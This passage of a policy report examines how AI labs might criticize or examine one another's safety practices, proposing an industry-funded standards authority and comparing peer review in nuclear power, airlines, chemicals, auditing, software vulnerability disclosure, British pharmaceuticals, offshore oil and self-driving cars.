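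In principle, these clauses give a lab a reason to criticize rivals, because a company that wants to drop an expensive safeguard could gain by proving that a competitor has none. But no lab is publicly known to have invoked such a clause. A likely reason is that OpenAI would have to announce that its own models were about to become less safe while accusing another lab. Anthropic's clause would not have required it to name the other developer.

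Rewriting the framework is easier, as the many quiet revisions Zhu traced suggest, and it requires no evidence about other labs. So outsiders can learn from the clauses when a lab might lower its safeguards, but not what it thinks of any competitor.

### An examiner paid for by the industry

If labs are badly placed to judge each other, they could pay an outside body to assess them. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that on July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led body for testing frontier models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that examines American stockbrokers and charges them for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began discussing the idea, and OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working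 to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The labs had first wanted the government to take part. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

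By late September they were planning to go ahead without government oversight. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting accidents
- turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific standards
- decide who is qualified to audit a lab

If a lab released a model without the tests it had promised, an examiner from a body like this could find that it had broken a written standard. No competitor would have to make the accusation, which rivals rarely do. The value to outsiders would depend largely on whether the authority published the finding and named the lab. The plans that became public in September did not settle this.

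The objections come from companies with their own interests. Zuckerberg argues that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI. He rejects common rules and a common pace for the whole industry, though he does not oppose independent evaluation. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells more chips when labs build faster, is wary of a uniform slowdown. Musk said "Dario is right" about slowing down, but he distrusts a body that would let the largest labs lead in writing the rules, according to 정.

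Musk competes with all three labs involved, but his worry is reasonable because whoever defines a "frontier model" decides which companies have to pay for an examination. Developers of open models fear that the standards could shut them out, and 李 reports that the first round of assessments was expected to leave out Meta and many of these developers anyway. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organization to respond to public concern.

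The choice of staff might answer some of these doubts. The labs had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Beth Barnes of METR was on a list of possible science advisers, though the organizers had not yet contacted everyone on it. Barnes has described how labs can make life harder for their critics without breaking any rules. An authority that depended on the labs for funding would be exposed to the same pressure.

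At that point the organizers hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had not decided who could join, or whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Until the authority opens, the project mainly shows outsiders which companies are willing to accept common rules.

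SAFA's biggest weakness may be that a lab expecting a bad result could stay out. The law generally requires American stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but the labs cannot compel a competitor to join SAFA, and in September President Trump was calling fears about AI "a hoax", as Claims Journal reports.

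## Which industries keep criticism between competitors private, and does it work?

Competitors in several industries have long judged each other in private, with very different results. American nuclear plants became much more reliable while their operators graded one another confidentially. Chemical companies that joined a private safety programme cut pollution no faster than companies outside it. In 2002 a competitor gave the accounting firm Arthur Andersen a favourable review a month after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. Airlines rarely mention each other's safety, but a government investigator publishes the causes of their accidents.

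### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that complying with regulations was not enough, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to help each other run their plants more safely. Every company that operates an American nuclear power plant belongs to it.

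INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including "peer evaluators" who work for other utilities. The team watches the operators, inspects the equipment, and tells the company's chief executive what it found. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but its president used to show them to the chief executives of all the member companies at a private annual meeting.

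Those executives had financial reasons to care about each other's ratings. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must help pay. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum charge from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees INPO's evaluations and can charge badly run plants more. And a serious accident anywhere might turn the public against every reactor. In his history of the industry after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged its self-regulation a surprising success.

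The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the legal rules, inspects plants, fines companies and can order a plant to shut down. INPO gives the NRC some of its reports voluntarily. The NRC refused a 1984 Freedom of Information Act request for copies, according to the Department of Justice. Eight years later an appeals court ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally release (Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992)). The reports drew on candid remarks by plant employees, who might have said less if they had expected their remarks to be published.

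### The warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's private warnings about Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, continued for more than two years without fixing the problem. Outsiders can follow the history because the company's president forwarded a confidential letter about it to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written the letter to the chairman of a committee of the company's board.

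In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive so. The team wrote that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant its lowest rating. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The evaluators had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved how people did their jobs, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

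The company's executives were defensive, so Pate sent another letter. In April 1986 he went to see them after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The NRC had similar concerns, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO visited again that autumn and raised the plant's rating one step, to 4.

On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on duty. The information came from General Electric engineers. The company that ran the plant had hired six of them a few months earlier, one for each shift, to make the operators more professional. The engineers first told the company's managers, and when that failed, they told the NRC. In later interviews, people who had worked at the plant described video games and rubber-band fights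 in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

INPO had correctly identified the plant's main problem more than two years before the shutdown, which is a strong point in favour of private expert review. But it could not make the company act, and people living near the plant did not see its warnings. Even after the shutdown, the company at first refused to let INPO read its internal investigation. It let one INPO manager look at the papers after Pate insisted.

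INPO's pressure seems to have worked better once the plant was closed. Pate told members of the board that the trouble started at headquarters. In his January 1988 letter, he called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that the company had removed operators and plant managers but apparently nobody in its head office. He asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. The chief executive and the president left that year, and the plant restarted in 1989.

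Most American plants improved a great deal in these decades. In 1980 they generated less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced running constantly at full power, and by the early 2000s they generated about 90 percent. A plant that seldom breaks down is usually safer too, but it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that senior figures told a presidential commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed the industry. The two it names were INPO's chief executive and Pate, by then its chairman emeritus.

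INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid in one spot, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the damage.

### Airlines that don't advertise safety

Airlines compete on fares, schedules and legroom, but by custom they don't claim to be safer than a rival, though in theory some of them should. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* (2012), shows that two airlines that differ in safety can both make a profit, because nervous passengers pay extra for the safer one and others choose the cheaper one. If both are equally safe and otherwise alike, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

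Savage argues that this theory fails in practice because passengers can't tell which of the mainstream airlines is safer. Crashes are too rare to reveal the difference, and even experts struggle to predict safety from staff training or maintenance. So an airline that spent more on safety would find it hard to charge for it, and boasting about its safety might scare people away from flying altogether. He cites a study of Taiwan, where an airline that had a crash lost about 22 percent of its monthly passengers for two and a half months. Competitors gained some of these passengers but still lost about 5 percent of their own traffic for a while.

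Robert Crandall, who ran American Airlines, attacked the custom in 1991. He wanted airlines to be able to discuss their maintenance as freely as their ham sandwiches and wine lists. He said American had already planned a commercial in case the Federal Aviation Administration began publishing each airline's figures, but American never made the commercial, according to the blog Fly the Branded Skies. The blog defends the custom, arguing that airlines might share less about their accidents if they competed on safety.

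### "4 engines 4 long haul"

The best-known breach of the custom came from the manufacturer Airbus in 1999, when its four-engine A340 was losing sales to Boeing's twin-engine 777. Airbus published an advertisement with a picture of a jet above a stormy ocean and the claim that over the Pacific, readers would want to be "in the middle of four engines". Gordon Bethune, the head of Continental Airlines, told Airbus that this "makes it more unlikely we would put our confidence in you". Other airlines also strongly criticized the advertisement, and Airbus withdrew it, according to Slate's *The Aviation Industry Can’t Give In to the Temptation to Compete* (2020).

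Airbus's airline customers punished the breach more effectively than Boeing could have. Many flew twin-engine planes across oceans and did not want passengers to hear that this was dangerous.

Three years later Airbus tried a milder slogan, "4 engines 4 long haul", on an enormous billboard at the Farnborough Air Show near London. Richard Aboulafia, the aviation analyst who wrote the Slate article, recalls that the industry again roundly denounced it. But Virgin Atlantic painted the slogan on the engines of its A340s, where it remained in January 2007, when the reporter James Wallace wrote a mocking open letter to the airline's chairman, Richard Branson. tommy777 (2007) reposted the letter on an aviation forum in *Time to paint over a slogan, VS*. Branson had said in 2002 that surveys showed passengers preferred four engines over the Atlantic, so some of the public probably shared the fear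 that Airbus was appealing to.

The FAA settled the argument the week Wallace wrote, when it issued a rule that held two-engine and four-engine airliners to the same standard on long routes. The agency noted that engines on long-range twin-engine flights now failed less than half as often as in the 1980s. By then, Airbus was designing its own two-engine plane.

The custom applies mainly to safety. In 2012 Airbus accused Boeing of making misleading claims about its planes' performance, and ran an advertisement showing a Boeing jet with a nose like Pinocchio's (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2012)). But after two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, neither Airbus nor the airlines that had declined to buy the plane used the crashes to win customers, according to Aboulafia.

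### Shared data and a public investigator

American airlines learn from each other's mistakes mostly by pooling information. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Since 2007 airlines have also contributed flight data to a common programme, where each can compare itself with the average but cannot look up a named competitor. Teams from airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government use such information to choose safety improvements, which the airlines mostly adopt voluntarily.

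After every airline crash in the United States, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates and publishes its findings, including any failings by the airline, the manufacturer or the FAA. The NTSB can't fine anyone or change the rules, but the FAA can do both and can also ground planes. Competitors don't need to point out the airline's mistakes, because the NTSB will do so with access to the wreckage, recordings and staff.

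After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York in February 2009, the NTSB criticized the pilots' handling of the plane and the airline's procedures, and Congress required co-pilots to have more flying experience. American airlines then went almost 16 years without another crash on that scale. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB soon reported that FAA data included more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near the airport in a little over three years. The data had been collected properly, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on it.

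Savage reports that mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records, so the custom of not comparing safety in advertisements hides little from most passengers. It may hide more on flights between continents. He quotes figures for 2000 to 2007 that put the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 800,000, or about 17 times higher, on airlines from the least safe group of developing countries.

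### Chemicals

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in October 1989, as public opinion turned against the industry. The share of people who viewed it favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association.

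King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less as a result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by the difference between its actual emissions and the emissions they predicted for its size and type of product.

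Suppose a plant emits 120 units when similar plants emit 100, an excess of 20. The next year it emits 115, but similar plants emit only 90, so its excess grows to 25 even though its own emissions fell. This comparison matters because the industry's total emissions fell by almost half in the period, and a company could easily have credited Responsible Care with an improvement that was happening everywhere.

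King and Lenox found that members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement was statistically significant in their main models, but not when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. However, that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The cautious conclusion is that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members. Non-members started improving faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to them.

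The chemical association relied on embarrassment and friendly help. It held thousands of meetings a year at which good companies could put pressure on bad ones, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how harshly competitors can punish each other. A company with a poor record could therefore join to improve its image, and members could stop trying. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses these problems as adverse selection and moral hazard.

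Barnett and King found that the programme also protected the industry's reputation, so investors had less reason to demand the changes that members were failing to make. The association did respond to such criticism, and by 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002).

### Auditing

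Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors. Every three years, each of the big American accounting firms used to have a competitor examine its work. Auditors' mistakes cause financial losses rather than deaths, but this system resembles what AI labs might try, because a few large firms competed for the same customers.

Deloitte & Touche was reviewing Arthur Andersen when Enron, an energy trader audited by Andersen, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after overstating its profits. Andersen's chief executive, Joe Berardino, agreed that Deloitte should extend the review to other offices, including the one in Houston, where Enron was based (Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001)). Deloitte looked at 240 audits from the year ending in August 2001 and concluded that there was "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards,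 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte had criticized Andersen's records of some procedures, its communication with the board committees that oversee audits, and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for the information they provided. None of this affected Deloitte's overall verdict. CNN (2002), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Securities and Exchange Commission staff had examined peer reviews of the five biggest firms and found what they considered major mistakes, which the final reports often ignored.

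Deloitte's favourable review may have been an honest mistake, since a reviewer who samples 240 audits can miss one disastrous client. But Deloitte also had reasons to be lenient, because another big firm would review it in turn and a damning report on Andersen might have made investors doubt every auditor. Unlike INPO's visitors, Deloitte's reviewers had no financial stake in preventing the next failure and did not work alongside a regulator with its own inspectors.

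Congress replaced the system in July 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose own staff inspect the firms. The board inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. But when it finds weaknesses in a firm's overall quality controls, it gives the firm 12 months to correct them and publishes the criticism only if the firm fails. Deloitte was the first of the four biggest firms to miss this deadline, in 2011.

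Public inspections can be corrupted too. In 2018 American prosecutors charged several people over a scheme in which employees of the board leaked to KPMG, another of the four, the list of audits the board planned to inspect. But the scheme suggests that people at KPMG feared a bad result, which few auditors seem to have feared under peer review.

### What AI developers have and lack

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company is doing and can punish it. For INPO, that outsider was the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had taken its assessment of a plant to the NRC only twice by 2000, so the threat of going to the NRC may have had more effect than actually doing so. When a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman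 said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal (2010)). Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the body might give its evaluations to insurers and regulators.

| | Nuclear power | Airlines | Chemicals, 1990s | Auditing, before 2002 | AI labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the work | INPO and the NRC | The FAA and, after a crash, the NTSB | Mostly the company itself | A competitor | Mostly the lab itself |
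| Strongest penalty behind the system | Shutdown | Grounding | Expulsion, not used by 2000 | An unfavourable report | Fines; in the EU, withdrawal of a model |
| Cost of a competitor's failure | A share of the damages | Some lost passengers | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation |
| Competition for customers | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The main American AI developers are about as few as the big auditors, so examining all of them is practical. They have much less to fear from regulators than nuclear plants do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a trivial sum for Anthropic after its share sale. The European Union's AI Act goes further, allowing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue and orders to withdraw a model from the European market. But no government is known to keep inspectors permanently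 inside a frontier lab, the way the NRC does at nuclear plants.

AI labs also don't share liability. If one of Birch's models causes a disaster, Alder owes the victims nothing. Suppose instead that five labs, including these two, split the cost of any accident equally. If an accident at Birch would cost 100, Alder would pay 20. If Alder could reduce the probability of that accident by 10 percentage points by inspecting Birch and pressing it to improve, it would save 2 on average, so spending 1 to do this would be worthwhile. Without the pool, Alder would gain only by avoiding whatever harm the accident would have done to its own reputation. The numbers are invented, but they show why nuclear operators had more reason than AI labs to be strict with each other. Unless the insurer charged Birch more for a bad record, a pool could also make Birch more careless, since the other labs would pay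 most of the bill.

Competition between AI labs makes it harder for them to copy INPO's visiting teams. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so a visitor from another company could learn a good procedure without taking the host's customers. An OpenAI researcher visiting Anthropic would see methods that OpenAI could use to win customers. Inspectors who work for no lab would avoid this problem. The planned standards authority for frontier AI could employ them, but it would still need someone to enforce its findings.

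A deadline like the auditors' would suit AI better than permanent secrecy, but it should be much shorter than 12 months because labs replace their models so quickly. A lab could fix a weakness in its safeguards before criminals heard of it, and would know that the criticism would become public if it did nothing. Philadelphia Electric had no such deadline, and INPO was still finding many of the same faults almost three years after its first warning to the chief executive.

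AI labs might come closest to what worked at Peach Bottom by adopting Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The General Electric engineers had that access, and over a few months of ordinary shifts they saw what operators could hide from a visiting team. They could also call the NRC when the company's managers did not listen.

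## Which industries let competitors criticize each other openly, and what follows?

Google pays researchers to find security flaws in other companies' software, and they publish the details after a set deadline. British drug companies report each other to a panel that publishes its rulings. Both arrangements have written rules and have run for years, so there is some record of what they achieve. Oil companies and self-driving car developers have no such rules, but their executives have criticized competitors after accidents or when asked to.

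### Google's deadline for other companies

In 2014, Google set up a team called Project Zero to look for software flaws that attackers could exploit. It examines widely used products from Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and others, as well as Google's own. For most of its history, it has privately sent the company responsible for the software a technical description of each flaw and allowed 90 days for a fix. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the description.

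Google's researchers had previously let vendors decide when to publish a flaw. Over more than a decade, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so keeping one secret did not necessarily keep users safe.

In January 2015 Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), security director Chris Betz wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that attackers almost never exploit a privately reported flaw before the fix is out, but that early publication makes such attacks more common. He also objected to companies looking for flaws in competitors'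 products, pressing them to meet a deadline, and then publishing before a fix existed.

Google replied in February without naming Microsoft. Google (2015) reported that vendors had so far fixed 154 of the flaws Project Zero had found, 85 percent of them within 90 days. It also softened the rule so that deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or American public holidays, and vendors would get extra time if they had scheduled a fix for the two weeks after the deadline. Under the new rule, Google would have waited for Microsoft. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, called the concessions "very reasonable" and thought they left the programme's main message intact.

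Research gives each company some support. Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that immediate publication of a flaw makes the vendor release its fix 35 days sooner, according to *The Sound of Silence* (2020). But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier work by Arora and others that found publishing a flaw increases attacks in the short run, as does releasing a fix. A publication deadline puts pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw while keeping it secret for a limited time.

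### How often vendors fix flaws in time

Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws with a 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, so they met the rule for 96.9 percent of the flaws. Google published the other 60 without a fix. The count leaves out flaws that the vendor declined to fix, which made up 14 of the 376 reports from 2019 to 2021.

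Schoen (2022) compared vendors over those three years.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| All vendors | 346 | 294 | 61 |

The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the team's choice of products also changed. Vendors may also fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of others because they know Google will publish them. This would show that the threat works, but it might also delay fixes for equally serious flaws that other people reported.

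A programme with a longer deadline gets slower fixes. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, *SoK* (2026) found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may use most of the time they get, but the two programmes handle different flaws, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

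### Google on its own list

Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has also announced the affected vendor and product and the date the deadline expires. It leaves out the technical details. Willis (2025) explained that these announcements were mainly for companies that build another vendor's software into their products. A phone maker, for example, can learn that the supplier of its graphics chip should soon have a fix to pass on.

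The list also shows which vendors have missed their deadlines. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and Google had known about two of those five since March 17. This is good evidence that the team does not spare its employer. Google's product teams also normally don't see the detailed reports on other vendors before the public does, so Google can't use them to protect its own products first.

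The rule leaves Google little room to single out a competitor, though Google can extend the deadline. By July 2025 it had done so for 10 of 2,103 flaws. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that affected most of the industry.

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero tightened its rule and said it will now publish every flaw after 90 days, whether or not the vendor has fixed it (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, and the 2015 grace period is gone. Project Zero made the change because of AI. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate individually, and attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

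Vendors told the team that a harsh deadline might make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or give up trying to meet the deadline. Silvanovich's answer was to shorten the deadline in stages. The Zero Day Initiative's vendors still take much longer than thirty days. Their median was 148 days in the latest quarter *SoK* covers, though that quarter includes only 28 fixed flaws.

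### British drug companies before a panel

Drug companies in the United Kingdom may compare their medicines with competitors' products but may not disparage those products. The main trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), sets this rule in its code. Anyone, including a competitor, can complain to its self-regulatory body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA). The ban resembles the property managers' rule that the FTC challenged in 2014, except that the British industry gives companies an official way to accuse each other.

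A company normally has to take its complaint to the competitor first. If talks fail, it sends its evidence to the PMCPA, where a manager decides whether the case should proceed. If it does, at least two members of a panel that excludes the manager judge the evidence from both companies. The complaining company must show that a breach is more likely than not. Either company can appeal to a board on which independent members outnumber drug company executives.

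The losing company pays part of the cost. According to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, an ABPI member paid £5,000 for each point it lost, or £13,000 if it also appealed and lost. Companies pay if their complaint fails as well as if they broke the code, which gives them a reason not to make weak accusations.

A drug company's complaint about a competitor can end in a public reprimand, as Pfizer's complaint about Sanofi did. On August 11, 2025, Pfizer complained about articles in the *Sunday Express*, a national newspaper, and the *Health Service Journal*, a trade magazine, and about two social media posts. PMCPA's *CASE/0689/08/25* records that Sanofi broke the code and was publicly reprimanded. Only the appeal board can impose this sanction, and by the end of May 2026 the complaints from 2025 had led to just one reprimand. Under PMCPA's rules, Sanofi also had to promise to stop the activity,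 pay the charges, and contribute £4,000 towards advertising the reprimand in the medical press. Pfizer's second complaint that day, about a Sanofi press release, also succeeded, according to PMCPA's *CASE/0688/08/25*.

In July 2026, eleven months after Pfizer complained, the PMCPA had not published its report on the reprimand. Outsiders knew that Sanofi had broken the code, but not exactly how. The PMCPA's published reports are detailed, because since 2024 they have included the full complaint and the company's full response.

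The talks beforehand can be bitter. Roche accused Bayer of promoting a medicine before regulators had approved it. Fierce Pharma's *Bayer found to have discredited pharma industry after Roche row* reports that Bayer accused Roche of making "false and disparaging" claims that Bayer had deliberately falsified documents. Bayer also said that senior Roche staff had offered to settle the matter at a meeting and then withdrew the offer. The panel ruled against Bayer, and the appeal board agreed. Other complaints fail, such as one by Britannia Pharmaceuticals about EVER Pharma, in which the panel found no breach. PMCPA (2025) gives the full text of that complaint, so a company that is cleared can point to a published report.

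Competitors rarely use the PMCPA's complaints procedure. Only ten of the 262 complaints it received in 2025 came from other drug companies. Nine of those proceeded, compared with five from 2024 and two from 2023. Most of the complaints that proceeded came from people who described themselves as health professionals, but the authority could not confirm this for 46 of them. Some of these people may have worked for competitors, so the official count of competitor complaints could be too low.

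The procedure is also slow. Cases from 2024 complaints took 52 weeks on average. The panel found at least one breach in 58 percent of the cases that proceeded that year, down from 74 percent for 2022. The figures don't show whether the drop reflects better behavior by companies or weaker complaints.

### The oil companies' walruses

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. Eight weeks later, with the well still leaking, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and the American arms of BP and Shell testified before a House subcommittee.

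The day before the hearing, the leaders of the congressional investigation had published a letter listing five BP decisions that seemed to have increased the danger. For example, BP had used six centralizers, although its contractor Halliburton had recommended 21. Centralizers keep a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can set evenly around it. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil told the subcommittee that his company "would not have drilled the well the way they did", and Marvin Odum of Shell gave a similar answer.

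But the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, had compared the five companies' plans for responding to a spill and said they were 90 percent identical. The same contractor had helped prepare all of them. Three companies besides BP had plans for protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico, and two had copied the telephone number of an expert who had died in 2005. Tillerson called the walruses an embarrassment. He also conceded that the industry was not well equipped to deal with a big spill, which is why it concentrated on preventing one.

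Both the executives and Markey had a point. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, which supports the executives' criticism of the well. But they were criticizing decisions that investigators had already made public, when it was too late to change them. A company outside the project could hardly have known about the centralizers in advance, but it could have read its own spill plan and noticed the mention of walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

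Three days after the hearing, the chief executive of Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well, called BP's decisions "reckless". BP wanted Anadarko to pay the same share of the spill's cost, so Anadarko had much to gain from blaming BP. Anadarko eventually paid BP $4 billion to settle.

The attention to the shared weakness helped prompt ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell to announce in July that they would spend $1 billion on equipment for containing a deep-water leak. The hearing was probably not the only reason, since the companies also needed to persuade the government to lift a ban on deep-water drilling.

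The hearing makes Amodei's response to the Hugging Face break-in look sensible, since he assumed that the same thing could happen at Anthropic. But that response can leave out real differences between companies. The oil companies shared a useless spill plan, yet BP had still made worse decisions about its well, and a competitor that said only "this could have been us" would have hidden that.

### Waymo and Tesla

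Tesla and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, are competing to run driverless taxis. In October 2025 an interviewer at a TechCrunch conference asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which companies were making the roads safer. She replied that she didn't know, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets". She added that a company that removes the driver and monitors the car remotely has to be open about the results. She did not name Tesla, but most listeners would have thought of it first.

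In November, Tesla published more detailed safety figures, including a claim that its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system drove about 5 million miles for each major collision. The timing suggests that Mawakana's remark, or the press coverage of it, had some effect. But the figures came from cars with a human driver supervising the system, not from the taxis, so Tesla only partly answered her.

Waymo was in a good position to make this complaint because it publishes its own crash data for researchers to download. American regulators require both Waymo and Tesla to report crashes, but in 2025 Tesla was asking them to keep its descriptions of the crashes confidential, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether its cars were at fault.

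In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stuck in the streets, and Musk, who also runs Tesla, posted that Tesla's robotaxis had been unaffected. His comparison was misleading because Tesla's cars in San Francisco still had people at the wheel. Executives of the two companies testified together before a Senate committee in February 2026, and both asked for national rules. It was Markey, by then a senator, who pressed Waymo about the workers in the Philippines who help its cars remotely.

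Mobileye, a former supplier, had been blunter about Tesla. It provided the camera technology for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, until the companies separated in 2016, after a driver in Florida had died while using Autopilot. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla answered that Mobileye was unhappy about Tesla developing its own technology, and either or both of these claims may have been true.

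In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot's design had let the driver stop paying attention for too long, which supported Shashua's criticism. But Tesla didn't recall about 2 million cars to strengthen the system's warnings until December 2023, after another agency had investigated for more than two years.

### Why some criticism is more useful

The table compares the conditions under which competitors criticized each other.

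| | Software flaws | British medicines | Oil hearing | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When criticism comes | After a fixed number of days | After private talks fail | Eight weeks after the explosion | When an executive chooses, or after an accident |
| How outsiders can check it | By repeating the attack | By reading the published report | Against documents from investigators | Against crash data, which Tesla partly withheld |
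| Who settles a dispute | Usually a technical demonstration | A panel and an appeal board | Investigators and courts | Safety agencies, after a year or more |
| The critic's own record | Google's products face the same deadline | The accused company can file its own complaint | Nearly the same spill plan | Waymo publishes its crash data |

Google and the British drug companies decide how they will criticize competitors before they know which ones they will criticize. Microsoft could object to Google's deadline, but it could not easily argue that Google had invented it to hurt Microsoft. Mawakana chose the moment and the standard herself when she criticized her competitors' secrecy, so a listener had more reason to wonder about her motives.

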